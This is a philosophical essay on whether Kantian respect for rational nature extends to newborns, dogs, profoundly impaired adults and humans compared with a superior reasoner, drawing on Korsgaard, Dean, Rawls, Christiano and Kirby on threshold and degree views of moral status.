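# Whether respect for rational nature protects beings of far lesser rationality

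## Kantian respect and the beings it seems to leave out

Kantian ethics is the family of moral theories that descends from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Its best-known claim is that every rational being is an end in itself, meaning that its existence limits what others may do to it, however useful it could be to them. Most people meet the idea as a principle about human beings. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that writers on medical research, the management of employees and criminal punishment appeal to it. But Kant based the principle on reason, not on membership of the human species, which raises the question of whether it protects beings that reason far less well than others. The question applies to newborns and dogs compared with ordinary adults, and would apply to ordinary adults compared with a being that reasoned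 vastly better than any human.

### The Formula of Humanity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant set out to find the supreme principle of morality. He called it the categorical imperative, a command that binds every rational being regardless of what that being wants. "Keep your promises if you want people to trust you" is not categorical, because it does not apply to anyone who does not care about trust. Kant worded the categorical imperative in several ways. The relevant one here is the Formula of Humanity (4:429 in the standard edition of his works), which tells each of us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

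Dean, in *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*, reports a rough consensus that Kant uses "humanity" to mean rational nature, rather than all and only members of our species. Scholars disagree about exactly which capacity rational nature is.

An end is usually something to bring about, like learning Chinese, and it gives reasons only to people who have adopted it. An end in itself, by contrast, already exists, and everyone has to take account of it. Kant describes it "only negatively", as something that nobody may act against. The entry *Kant’s Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with self-preservation. People who want to stay alive do not spend the day producing their own survival, but they do avoid picking fights with mobsters. Dean similarly points out that the formula does not require anyone to have as many children as possible to increase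 the number of rational beings. But Kant thinks that taking others seriously as ends also means furthering their ends, as far as one can.

Kant argues for this by elimination. A categorical imperative, he says, requires something of absolute worth. The things people desire do not have it, because they would be worthless without the desires. The desires do not have it either, since any rational being would wish to be free of them. Natural beings without reason have worth only as means, which leaves rational nature. Kant adds that each human being necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same rational ground, so the principle holds for everyone. Dean calls this stage of the argument "remarkably cryptic", and Kant himself marks its last step as a postulate to be defended later. The exclusion of beings without reason is notable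 for the question of weaker reasoners because Kant makes it in one sentence, with no separate argument that only reason could give a being absolute worth.

The word "merely" also matters, because people use one another all the time. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the airport, and this is fine if the passenger pays the agreed fare, because the driver chose this work and can consent to the arrangement. In Kant's example, a man borrows money on a promise to repay it, knowing that he never will. The lender cannot share the purpose of this transaction, since the plan works only as long as she does not know what it is. Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, holds that to treat someone as a mere means is to use her in a way to which she literally could not consent, as when deception or coercion leaves her no chance to do so. Kleingeld (2020) discusses the problems of four other readings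 before offering her own, on which the prohibition constrains the agent's practical reasoning. The choice of reading matters because neither a newborn nor a dog can consent to anything, so an unadjusted consent test would either condemn every use of them or not apply to them at all.

### Dignity and price, persons and things

Kant distinguishes price from dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. For example, a taxi company can replace a wrecked car with another of the same value, but hiring a new driver does not make up for the death of the old one. Kant says that skill and hard work have a market price, while wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price", which depends on people's taste. He assigns dignity only to morality and to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality".

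Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that dignity is a status that calls for respect, not a very large value that calls for promotion. Suppose each person had a value so high that no quantity of mere things could outweigh it. Five persons could still outweigh one, so the theory would recommend sacrificing one to save five, which is the sort of trade that dignity is supposed to rule out. Many Kantians, including Korsgaard, do speak of the value of humanity. But she agrees that persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice a person for the sake of a greater total benefit to others. She writes that Kantians have had no greater weapon than inviolability against utilitarianism, the theory that we ought to promote the greatest good of the greatest number.

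At 4:428 Kant divides beings into two groups. Those without reason have "only a relative worth as means", and he calls them things. He calls rational beings persons, because their nature "already marks them out as ends in themselves". There is no third group, so a dog is a thing, as a chair is.

Kant seems to have seen this. In a later essay on the beginnings of human history, which Korsgaard quotes, he imagines the first man to tell a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use, not its own. From then on, the man saw animals as instruments and no longer as fellow creatures. Kant also condemned tormenting animals, but in the remark Korsgaard sets beside this passage, he objects that it demeans the tormentor.

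### Moral standing and moral status

A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, to any extent. Its moral status is how much, or in what way, it counts compared with others. Many philosophers use the two terms interchangeably, and *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does too, but whether a being counts and how it counts compared with others are separate questions. Someone may think that a dog's pain is a reason not to hurt it, for the dog's own sake, and also think it right to kill the dog if that is the only way to save a child. This person grants the dog standing but not equal status. Kant's division between persons and things rules out this view, since persons get full protection and things get none.

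Something has moral standing when it can be wronged. Vandals who scratch a stranger's car wrong the stranger, not the car. If they kick a stranger's dog, most of us would say they wrong the dog as well as its owner.

Philosophers who recognise degrees of moral status call the highest degree full moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its core as a stringent presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or otherwise interfering with it, even to save several others with the same status. The presumption may give way when very many lives are at stake, but even then there is still something to regret.

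We can easily misjudge status from our reactions to particular cases. It may be worse for a father to kill his own child than to kill a stranger's, but that is because he is her father, and the two children have the same status. Likewise, a rescuer who pulls a woman from a fire before a rabbit may simply think that she has more to lose by dying, which is compatible with giving them both the same status.

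Another distinction is between moral agents, who have duties, and beings with moral standing, to whom agents can owe duties. The second definition is roughly the one Shepherd gives for moral status in *Preliminaries*. An ordinary adult is both. Some philosophers hold that agents can owe duties only to a being that can itself owe duties. *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that this condition would exclude infants, young children and people with the most serious cognitive disabilities. Kant's claim that duty rests on "the relation of rational beings to one another" encourages this view. But even in his theory, a being can have moral standing without having duties. A perfectly good will would do what is right without any constraint, so for Kant it has no duties, but it would still be a rational being and hence an end in itself.

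### Five test cases

The arguments about unequal reasoners look different depending on which beings one considers, so it helps to use the same five throughout.

Nearly everyone, Kantian or not, agrees that an ordinary adult is an end in itself or has full moral status.

A newborn cannot yet weigh reasons, make a promise or recognise a moral demand, but will normally grow into someone who can. Korsgaard thinks this is enough for Kantian respect. On her reading of Kant, infants are already rational beings, at a stage of life when reason is undeveloped.

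The third case is an adult who has had a profound cognitive impairment from birth and has never developed the capacities at issue. This case is easy to abuse. Few philosophers doubt that people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities have the capacities that full status is said to require, and a Kantian can say the same of virtually everyone with Down syndrome or autism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the category as a stipulation and not as a diagnosis. The philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anybody falls into it. Jeff McMahan replies that somebody very probably does, since the brain develops continuously and its development can stop at any point. Even if he is right, it is extremely hard to tell from the outside that a particular person lacks a capacity and does not merely fail to show it. Disability scholars add that readers will hear these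 arguments as being about real people, whatever the philosophers stipulate. (Dementia is a different matter, because a person with dementia once had the capacities in question.)

A dog feels pain, wants things and learns. For example, a puppy that has met a porcupine avoids porcupines afterwards. Korsgaard calls this ability to learn intelligence. She distinguishes it from rationality, the ability to notice that one is inclined to do something and ask whether one should, which she believes dogs lack.

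The superior reasoner is any being that reasons vastly better than humans do. Kant allowed for such beings, since he took God to be more perfectly rational than we are and thought there might well be rational beings on other planets. Modern Kantians add artificial agents to the list, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is doubtful that anyone is close to building one that would be a person in Kant's sense. Korsgaard's distinction applies to superior reasoners too. A being might far outdo us at learning and planning but never ask whether it should do what it is inclined to do.

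### From rational beings to human beings

Many people who like the Formula of Humanity take it to show that all humans are ends in themselves and that no animals are. It does not show this without help. The full argument would need four premises:

1. Every rational being is an end in itself.
2. Every human being is a rational being.
3. Only rational beings are ends in themselves.
4. No non-human animal is a rational being.

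The first two premises give the conclusion about humans, and the last two give the conclusion about animals. Premise 1 alone implies nothing about dogs, since it allows that a being could be an end in itself for some other reason. Kant accepted premise 3, but one can drop it and keep the rest. Korsgaard does something like this when she argues that animals are ends in themselves too.

The harder problem is that "rational being" must mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means a being that can now recognise moral principles and act on them, premise 4 holds, at least for dogs, but premise 2 is false of newborns and of adults with profound impairments. If it means a being that can learn and pursue what it wants, premise 2 is much more plausible, but premise 4 fails. A defender could also say that a being is rational if it belongs to a species whose typical members reason. Premises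 2 and 4 are then both true, but premise 1 needs a new defence, because Kant argued for the worth of rational nature, not for the worth of belonging to a group in which it is common.

Kantians disagree about how to respond. Some, such as Allen Wood, concede that a few human beings are not ends in themselves and look for other reasons to treat them well. Patrick Kain argues that, on Kant's own theories of biology and psychology, all human beings have the relevant nature. Others supplement Kant with arguments he did not give. Non-Kantians face the difficulty too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the main accounts of moral status and suggests that none has fully explained why infants and cognitively impaired humans should have full status when most animals do not.

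An ordinary adult reasons better than a dog and decides what happens to it. A superior reasoner would stand in the same relation to the adult. If humans may discount the dog simply because it reasons so much less well than they do, then the superior reasoner may discount humans for the same reason. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of human dignity needs a feature that the ordinary adult has and the dog lacks, and that would not raise one's status further if one had more of it. But most of the features that philosophers propose come in degrees, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* stresses, so the defender has to say how much is enough and why the line falls just below us and not just above.

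The two situations are not perfectly alike. An adult can object to a superior reasoner, bargain with it and ask for its reasons, but a dog can do none of this with us. The adult also clearly has duties, whereas a superior reasoner has them only if it is a moral agent and not just very clever. Kant wrote that a human being's absolute worth is the standard for judging him "by whoever it may be, even by the highest being". He based that worth on autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law, which dogs presumably lack and newborns do not yet exercise.

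## Which capacity counts as rational nature

Kant gave different accounts of what makes a being an end in itself. In some passages he identifies it with the power to choose goals, in others with the power to act on the moral law, and in a few he suggests that only someone actually committed to morality qualifies. Modern Kantians have defended each of these answers, and Korsgaard gives another, the ability to examine one's own reasons. A being could have a great deal of one of these powers and none of another, so the choice between them determines whom the Formula of Humanity protects.

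### The capacity to set ends

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that what distinguishes humanity from animality is the capacity to set oneself an end, "any end whatsoever" (6:392). Setting an end is more than wanting something. Someone trying to quit smoking may want a cigarette all afternoon without making it her goal to have one. The end does not have to be sensible or moral. In *Kant's Menschheit and Its Interpretations*, Chaly finds Kant's sentence at the centre of much recent English-language work on Kant (*Menschheit* is German for "humanity").

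Dean (2021), in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, sets out Korsgaard's early argument for valuing this capacity, which starts from the things we choose. Suppose someone decides to run a marathon. On Korsgaard's view, finishing it is then valuable because a rational agent chose it, not because of anything in the marathon itself. She concludes that if rational choice gives our ends their value, the power of rational choice must itself have unconditional value. This last step is doubtful, since a source need not have the property it confers, just as a mint makes coins legal tender without being legal tender itself.

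Ordinary adults set ends, and so would a superior reasoner. A newborn does not yet, and the adult with a profound impairment from birth never has. The dog is harder to place, because a dog that digs under a fence to get at the neighbour's rubbish is obviously pursuing something. If that is enough, dogs are ends in themselves on this reading. Allen Wood's definition excludes them by requiring a capacity to set ends "according to reason". But the capacity comes in degrees on either definition. A three-year-old can plan the next ten minutes, an adult can plan a retirement, and a superior reasoner could presumably manage far more ends over far longer periods.

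Another passage in the same book counts heavily against this reading. At 6:434–5 Kant says that a human being's understanding and ability to set ends give him only an extrinsic value, or price, for his usefulness. Being the subject of "morally practical reason" raises him above all price.

### The capacity to act on the moral law

Kant describes this capacity in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he lists three predispositions to good in human nature (6:26–28). Animality covers the drives that don't require reason: self-preservation, sex and the care of offspring, and the wish for company. Humanity, as he uses the word here, is a kind of self-love that requires reason, because it involves comparing ourselves with others to judge whether we are happy. A man who feels poor only after seeing his neighbour's new car uses reason in this way. Personality is the capacity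 to respect the moral law "as in itself a sufficient incentive of the will". A shopkeeper has it if the thought that overcharging a child is wrong could be enough to stop him, whatever he stood to gain.

The word "humanity" probably means something different on this list than it does in the Formula. On the list, it means reason in the service of other motives. Chaly points out that a being with only this capacity would lack autonomy, on which Kant bases dignity. Kant also describes personality as the idea of humanity considered purely intellectually. Personality is therefore the better candidate for what the Formula requires us to treat as an end.

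Kant adds in a footnote that a being can have reason that cannot, on its own, determine what the being chooses. A superior reasoner might therefore lack personality in Kant's sense. If so, on this reading it would not be an end in itself, while a slow-witted but conscientious adult would be.

Kant seems to think that personality does not come in degrees, although people use it more or less well. He says nobody can root out this predisposition. He distinguishes grades of moral failure, from the weak person, who means well but gives in, to the wicked person, who puts other motives ahead of the moral law, but all of them still have the capacity. As Korsgaard notes, he also believed that anyone who knows what she ought to do can be motivated to do it. Someone who does not share this belief may well think that people differ in how much moral considerations can move them, much as they differ in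 how far they can run.

Dogs presumably lack personality. Newborns and profoundly impaired adults have it only if an undeveloped predisposition counts, even one that will never develop. Kant says that the predispositions belong to the possibility of human nature, which suggests that he would include every human being, but he does not discuss these cases there.

### Korsgaard on rationality and intelligence

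In her 2004 Tanner Lecture, Korsgaard explains what a being must be able to do before it can act on a moral law. She starts with how animals act. On the theory she finds in Kant, every action involves an incentive and a principle. The incentive is a perception or thought of something as, say, edible or dangerous, and the principle determines what the animal does about it. A mouse's movement is an incentive for a cat, whose principle is to chase small scurrying things. Korsgaard calls an animal's principles its instincts, whether innate or learned.

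An intelligent animal, like the puppy that learned to avoid porcupines, adds new principles to the ones it has. It could keep making more and subtler connections indefinitely, but its attention would stay on the things it wants or fears. A rational animal who sees a beehive is also aware that she fears it and that her fear inclines her to run. Korsgaard calls this being conscious of the grounds of one's beliefs and actions "as grounds". It allows the rational animal to ask whether she should run, perhaps because a child is standing next to the hive. The same goes for belief. An intelligent animal that has learned to connect dark clouds with rain will expect rain when it sees them, but a person can also notice that she is treating the clouds as evidence and ask whether she should.

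Rationality in this sense is a capacity for normative self-government, the capacity to judge the principles one is inclined to follow and to act on that judgement. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, defines it as the capacity to be motivated by the thought that one ought to do something. This is close to what Kant calls personality, but broader, since a person also governs herself when she rejects a careless inference. Allen Buchanan's criterion for being a person, accountability for reasons, is related. Korsgaard adds that once we are aware of a principle, we must endorse or reject it, and if we simply carry on, we implicitly endorse it.

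Korsgaard uses the distinction between rationality and intelligence against Mary Midgley. In *Persons and Non-Persons*, Midgley begins with the trial of two people who freed two dolphins from a University of Hawaii research institute in 1977, and asks whether a dolphin is a person. According to Korsgaard, Midgley treats "rational" and "intelligent" as synonyms, and therefore wonders how intelligent an animal has to be to have moral standing on Kant's account. If Korsgaard is right, that question is confused, because a dolphin may lack rationality however clever it is, and no degree of intelligence would be enough to give it standing.

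In practice, intelligence and rationality work together. A person who can think about the connection between bees and stings, rather than merely follow it, can wonder whether all striped insects sting and then find out. Korsgaard is tempted to think that this is one reason humans seem so much more intelligent than other animals. A large gap in intelligence may therefore be evidence of a difference in rationality, even though the two are different.

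Of the five test cases, Korsgaard's definition clearly includes the ordinary adult and, if she is right about dogs, excludes the dog. It includes the superior reasoner only if that being assesses its own principles. Newborns and profoundly impaired adults do not assess their own principles, but Korsgaard still counts infants as rational beings. She also counts people with severe impairments, but acknowledges that this needs a defence, which she does not give in the lecture.

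### How reflective a being has to be

The distinction answers Midgley's question, but we can ask a similar question about how reflective a being must be to have a rational nature. Korsgaard (2022), in *Precis of fellow creatures*, says that rational beings are aware of the considerations that move them, can evaluate those considerations and can change their conduct accordingly. People differ in all these respects. One man snaps at a colleague because he is hungry, but believes he did it because the colleague was rude. Another knows he should not have a third drink and has it anyway. Most adults drive to work without reviewing their principles, and a small child may only occasionally ask "should I?" A superior reasoner might always notice everything that moved it.

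Korsgaard could reply that any amount of the capacity is enough. A line between never and sometimes is not arbitrary, as a minimum height of six feet would be. A being that can ask whether it should do something, even rarely and badly, faces a question that other beings do not, and we can argue with it about the answer. This fits her view that people who are unable to reason well are still rational beings. The reply gives a principled place to draw the line, but it does not show that everyone above the line has the same status, which Rawls's idea of a range property is meant to show.

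The reply also assumes a clean break between never and sometimes, but Korsgaard says that it is an empirical question which creatures fit her categories, that some other animals may turn out to be rational, and that her distinctions may be too coarse. She also describes simpler kinds of self-awareness, such as recognising oneself in a mirror or knowing one's place in a hierarchy. Suppose a hungry wolf holds back from a carcass while a dominant wolf eats. Korsgaard would say that one instinct is overpowering another, whereas a rational animal can hold back because it judges that eating would be wrong. The difference is real, but it is hard to tell from the outside which is happening.

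Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, also challenges the break. He argues that animals are probably self-conscious if they reason about how to get what they want and individuals come up with new solutions. If such animals exist, a certain kind of intelligence would be a sign of self-consciousness, and Midgley's question would look less confused. But an animal might know what it is trying to do without ever asking whether it should. Korsgaard's distinction between these two abilities therefore seems sound, though her belief that it falls exactly between humans and all other animals is much less secure.

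### Dean's good-will reading

In *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, Richard Dean identifies the end in itself with a good will, which he defines as the will of a rational being committed to morality. He therefore thinks that no mere capacity makes a being an end in itself. His main argument starts with two claims in the *Groundwork*: only a good will is good without qualification, and only humanity is an end in itself. An end in itself has value for everyone, whatever they want. Dean reasons that it must then have value in all circumstances, which is what "good without qualification" means. Conversely, if something is valuable in all circumstances, its value cannot depend on what people want, so it must be an end in itself. Dean concludes that humanity and a good will are the same thing, because only humanity fits one description, only a good will fits the other, and whatever fits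 one must fit both.

Joshua Glasgow objects that goodness and humanity have different kinds of value. Goodness is something to preserve or bring about, while humanity has a moral status that we have to acknowledge. Dean answers that Kant uses the same word, *Wert*, for both and never mentions such a distinction. But one word can cover two kinds of value, and there is a good case for separating them. In a review of Dean's 2006 book, *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory*, Frierson argues that the capacity for choice is always an end in itself but is not always good. We may refuse to give a murderer a gun, but we may not torture him into giving up his plans, because his capacity for choice limits what we may do to him even when he uses it for evil.

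The good-will reading excludes the dog, the newborn and the profoundly impaired adult. It also excludes any ordinary adult or superior reasoner who is not committed to morality. In the *Religion*, Kant denies that anyone can be morally good in some ways and evil in others. On his view a person either has a good disposition or does not, so a good will does not come in degrees, although good people can be weak.

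Dean does not want to license the abuse of everyone else. As Frierson reports, he gives three reasons for treating all rational agents as if they had good wills:

- We can never be sure who has a good will, so we should presume that people do, as a court presumes innocence.
- Vicious people could still acquire a good will, and we should not get in the way.
- Moral rules are the rules that an imagined union of people with good wills would agree on. Most of them would care about how we treat sentient beings, so the rules would forbid mistreating them.

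Frierson finds none of these reasons sufficient. The first conflicts with Kant's view that we can sometimes tell that people are evil. The second implies that we should let a selfish man choose his own holiday only because doing so may improve him, and Kant denies that we have a duty to make others morally better. The third leaves people without good wills dependent on what good people happen to care about. The three reasons give even less protection to beings that reason far less well than ordinary adults. The first requires doubt about whether someone is committed to morality, and nobody has that doubt about a newborn. The second could protect the newborn, but not an adult who will never develop a will of the relevant kind. Only the third protects that adult or the dog, and only as long as others are fond of them.

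Denis (2010), in *Humanity, Obligation, and the Good Will*, raises a different problem for Dean's reading of humanity as a good will. Kant holds that only a person can place others under an obligation, and he connects being a person with having humanity. But bad people can place us under obligations too, as when a crook lends me money and I owe it to him. If the crook has humanity, humanity cannot be a good will. Dean's reading is a minority view, but it has later supporters, including Fasoro (2019), in *Humanity as a Duty to Oneself*.

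### Whether a capacity can command respect

Dean has a more general argument that does not depend on the good-will reading. He agrees that we should respect everyone, or nearly everyone, but doubts that the reason is some capacity that everyone has. "Capacity" can mean an unrealised potential or a developed ability. A teenager who has never touched a piano may have the capacity to become a great pianist, and a concert pianist has the capacity to play Liszt tonight. Not everyone has a well-developed ability to reason or to act morally. Perhaps everyone has the potential, but Dean thinks it is a peculiar basis for morality.

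Potential normally gives us a reason to develop it, and not much else. A professor who spots a gifted student should encourage her. If an assassin kills a politician who could have ended a long war, we mourn her potential because it can no longer be realized. A duty to develop potential would also give the wrong explanation of ordinary wrongs. Beating a child may well stunt her moral growth, but that is not the main reason it is wrong.

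Dean considers the reply that a potential and an ability are the same trait in different degrees, as dull red and bright red are both red. He answers with the example of poison dart frogs, which get their poison from the insects they eat. A captive frog on another diet is only potentially poisonous, and nobody would handle a wild frog as they would a captive one. He also considers Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which people earn by their merits, and recognition respect, which means giving something proper weight in deciding what to do. Dean accepts the distinction but says that it only allows for universal respect and does not establish which feature of people calls for it.

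The best reply is that Dean's contrast leaves too little room for abilities that people have but use badly. An adult who makes hopeless plans and rarely questions her motives is like someone who speaks poor French. The adult can still tell us why she did something, refuse her consent or demand that we stop. A newborn is like someone who has yet to learn any French. The captive frog resembles the newborn because it has no poison at all.

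Korsgaard's reading of Kant explains why this ability might call for respect even in someone who uses it badly. On her reading, Kant identifies being an end in itself with being able to place others under an obligation, rather than starting from the value of rational beings and deriving our obligations from that. Respecting someone's capacity is then less like nurturing a talent than like a court recognising someone's right to bring a case before judging its merits. This also helps with another of Dean's objections, that there would be no reason to develop the bare capacity if it already had the highest value, since a citizen with a full right to vote still has reason to learn to vote well.

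This reply protects ordinary adults, including foolish and wicked ones, but not newborns, who cannot yet make a claim or answer one. A Kantian who wants to include newborns on the basis of reason therefore has to appeal to potential after all. Paul Formosa accepts an unrealised capacity as the object of respect. Even potential may not be enough to include an adult with a profound impairment from birth, because it is unclear in what sense she has it.

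## Whether respect is owed by threshold or by degree

Suppose Korsgaard is right that rational nature is the ability to ask whether one should do what one is inclined to do. People differ in how often they ask this and how well they answer it, just as they differ in how well they set ends and respond to moral reasons. If one of these capacities gives people their status, and they have it to different degrees, it is puzzling that their status should be equal.

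### The puzzle of basic equality

Christiano, in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, states the puzzle as three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. A person's status depends on how much she has of certain traits, such as rationality.
2. People have relevantly different amounts of these traits.
3. People have equal status.

People of equal status can be treated differently. A court may imprison a thief and not his honest neighbour, but it would imprison the neighbour too if he stole. The puzzle is about the status people have before they do anything to deserve better or worse treatment.

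The argument for status by degree is that if reason is valuable enough to give someone status, then more reason should be more valuable and give her more status. The philosopher Richard Arneson calls this a "pressure of reason". Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, treats it as a presumption that defenders of equality have to rebut.

Invented numbers make the options easier to compare. Suppose we could measure rational capacity in a single unit, and that a dog has 2 units, a young child 15, adult A 60, adult B 90 and a superior reasoner 6,000. The table shows their status under three rules. The proportional rule divides each score by 60, so adult A's status is 1.

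| Being | Capacity | One threshold, at 50 | Proportional status | Two thresholds, at 50 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | Below full status | 0.03 | Below both |
| Young child | 15 | Below full status | 0.25 | Below both |
| Adult A | 60 | Full status | 1 | First level |
| Adult B | 90 | Full status | 1.5 | First level |
| Superior reasoner | 6,000 | Full status | 100 | Second level |

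A single threshold gives both adults and the superior reasoner equal status. It leaves open whether the dog and the child, who fall below it, have a lesser status or none. A defender who wants to include the child but not the dog therefore needs a further premise, perhaps about what the child will become.

Proportional status distinguishes the child from the dog, but it also makes adult B count 1.5 times as much as adult A. The superior reasoner counts a hundred times as much as adult A, who counts only thirty times as much as the dog. If a thirtyfold gap is enough to justify setting aside the dog's interests, the superior reasoner would also be justified in setting aside adult A's.

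If there are two thresholds and human adults pass only the first, they are still equal to one another, but a superior reasoner who passes both ranks above them. An argument for equality among humans may therefore not protect them from a superior reasoner unless it also shows that there is no second, higher threshold. Christiano thinks we have a clear enough idea of what might lie above such a threshold, since people have traditionally taken God and the angels to have a higher status than humans because of their far greater reason.

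### Rawls's range property

The best-known defence of a threshold is in section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the political philosopher John Rawls. He says that we owe equal justice to moral persons, meaning beings capable of a conception of their own good and a sense of justice, "at least to a certain minimum degree". He compares this to being inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge. Rawls calls such a property a range property. Adults A and B differ in capacity, but both are above the threshold of 50, so they have the range property equally.

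This shows that equal status is compatible with unequal capacities, but not why we should care about this range rather than another. Being above 80 is also a range property, which only adult B has, and so is being between 50 and 1,000. Kirby, following Arneson, points out that we can always propose a slightly higher or lower line and ask what makes it worse. If status rests directly on being within the range, we have no further reason to give.

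In the example, Arneson's challenge is to explain why the difference between 49 and 51 should matter so much when the difference between 60 and 90 does not matter at all. Many useful rules, such as a voting age, are open to the same complaint. People don't suddenly become wise at eighteen, but a country needs a voting age that officials can apply. This defence works for voting because we don't think that a seventeen-year-old matters less than an eighteen-year-old. Status is about who matters and how much, so convenience seems to be the wrong sort of reason for a threshold of status.

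A utilitarian could still accept convenience as a reason to treat people as equals. Christiano, citing Arneson, describes the view that we should treat everyone as equals because we can't reliably tell who is more rational, our biases would distort the attempt, and people resent being treated as inferiors. These are good reasons for a policy of equality. But relying on them means giving up the idea that people really are equals, and they would matter little to a superior reasoner that could measure our rationality accurately and had nothing to fear from our resentment.

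### Looking for a break in the scale

A better answer to Arneson would be that something new appears at the threshold. A slight increase in an aeroplane's speed, for example, can matter because it allows the aeroplane to take off. Christiano thinks a genuine threshold requires a large change of this kind at the line and only negligible differences above it, though the line may be fuzzy. He objects that Rawls does not defend any such break.

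His own candidate for the change is close to Korsgaard's. Other mammals anticipate the future and follow something like social norms, but persons can understand values as values, question the norms they live by and revise them. He cites science, philosophy and changing ideas about morality as evidence that humans have an ability that other animals lack. If he is right, the line at 50 matters because only beings above it have this ability.

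But aeroplanes that have taken off do not all fly equally well. Kirby makes the corresponding point by distinguishing a range property, such as being more than ten metres long, from what he calls a bare property, such as having a length. To have a bare property is to have some capacity to any degree. He argues that most recent defenders of thresholds, including Christiano, in fact rely on bare properties. A bare property helps to explain why 49 and 51 differ, because one being can reflect on its norms and the other can't. But reflection itself comes in degrees, which leaves open why adult B's greater power of reflection does not give her a higher status. Christiano agrees that the break between 49 and 51 is only half of what a threshold requires.

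Christiano has a partial answer for the other half. The rule against using people merely as means is not comparative, since it applies to each person separately. We can know that nobody may trick one adult out of her savings without knowing how well another adult reasons. Kirby replies that we can easily imagine a hierarchy in which some people have a stronger right than others not to be used, and that this has arguably been the dominant political theory in history. Christiano allows that the reasons might differ in strength when they conflict, for example if one of two people in a lifeboat must go overboard.

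Kirby correctly notes that a right against being used could vary in strength, but whether it does depends on why people have it. If adult A's ability to run her own life is why others may not take it over, then adult B's running her own life better is no reason to let B take over A's. The non-comparative reading therefore supports protection against exploitation quite well, but it gives much less guidance on whom to save when we cannot save everyone.

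### Opacity respect

Ian Carter tries to answer Arneson without denying that the difference between 60 and 90 is real. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that respecting people requires us to treat them as opaque. Once someone has the minimum capacities of a moral agent, we should view her from the outside and not examine how much capacity she has. Carter calls this attitude opacity respect. A polling clerk does something similar when he checks that a voter is registered but does not ask how well she understands the national budget.

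Carter's view that we should not measure people's capacities above the minimum is an attractive account of how citizens and officials should treat one another, but Christiano raises two objections to it as an account of why people are equal. The first is that we have to assess people's capacities to find out whether they meet the minimum, and it is unclear why we should then stop if there might be another important threshold higher up. In the example, Carter would let us check whether the superior reasoner is above 50 but not whether it is above 1,000. If a higher status is possible, stopping at 50 ignores something morally important. If it is not, whatever rules it out is the real argument for equality. The second objection is that a duty not to measure people shows only that we should treat them as equals, not that they are equals.

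Kirby questions whether there is such a duty. On his reading, Carter thinks that if we looked closely at people's capacities, we would explain their agency away and could no longer praise, blame or resent them. But courts routinely look this closely. Under the common law defence of provocation, a killer who suddenly lost control is guilty of manslaughter rather than murder, and the court still holds him responsible. Christopher Bennett defends Carter by saying that courts are only working out what the defendant can truly be said to have done. Kirby answers, convincingly, that they cannot work this out without assessing how much control the defendant had.

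### Whether dignity has a quantity

Kant's contrast between dignity and price suggests another reply to Arneson. Saying that adult B has one and a half times adult A's dignity would treat dignity as a very high price. If Kant is right, the proportional column of the table is mistaken, because it assigns numbers to something that has no quantity.

This is a strong argument against proportional status, but statuses can be ranked without being quantified. A colonel outranks a captain, although it makes no sense to say she has 1.5 times his rank. Someone could therefore hold that a superior reasoner has higher dignity than we do without saying how much higher. The argument also does not explain why dignity should begin at 50.

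Christiano discusses a more radical version, on which "dignity" only summarizes the duties we have to persons, so there is nothing to measure. On this version, dignity can no longer explain those duties. If a slave owner asks why he may not own another adult, the answer "because she has dignity" would only repeat that he may not. Christiano thinks a real explanation has to appeal to the great worth of persons, because morality sometimes demands heavy sacrifices for their sake. He also thinks we owe more to persons than to animals, and more to animals than to plants, because they differ in worth.

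A Kantian can try to explain why differences in rationality above the threshold do not affect the respect owed, without assigning anyone an amount of worth. On Korsgaard's reading, an end in itself is a being that can place others under an obligation, and this ability does not obviously increase with intelligence. If adults A and B each lend a man £100, he owes each of them £100, even if B is much better at arithmetic. This is probably the most promising explanation, though it still leaves out dogs and newborns.

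Kirby suggests a way to derive equality from the differences themselves, based on an argument by the philosopher Herbert Spiegelberg. Boxes of different sizes hold different amounts, but each can be anything from empty to full. Likewise, people differ in how much good they can do, but each can do anything from none to all of the good within her power. Spiegelberg thinks the moral value of what we do depends on the proportion of that good we achieve. In Kirby's version, this value is *m* = *e*/*r*, where *e* is the good someone achieves and *r* is the most she could have achieved.

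Suppose, for simplicity, that the most good each being could do equals its score in the table. If adult A achieves 45 of her possible 60, then *m* = 0.75. Adult B would have to achieve 67.5 to reach the same *m*, and the superior reasoner 4,500. All three can reach any value of *m* between 0 and 1, so they are equals in this respect, however much they differ in how much good they can do. This is true even if the difference between 60 and 90 is not negligible, and the superior reasoner ranks no higher than the two adults.

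It is hard to derive an equal right not to be used from an equal ability to earn moral credit. Kirby suggests, as a line of research rather than a finished defence, that people with this equal ability should also have equal opportunities to make the world better. That may support sharing out opportunities, but it falls far short of showing that they are inviolable.

### Status or talent

Even if there is a real break between persons and other animals, adults A and B still differ in rational capacity. Christiano sees a dilemma in how to treat this difference. We can accept that it affects their status to some degree, or we can treat it like a difference in natural talent, which does not make anyone matter more.

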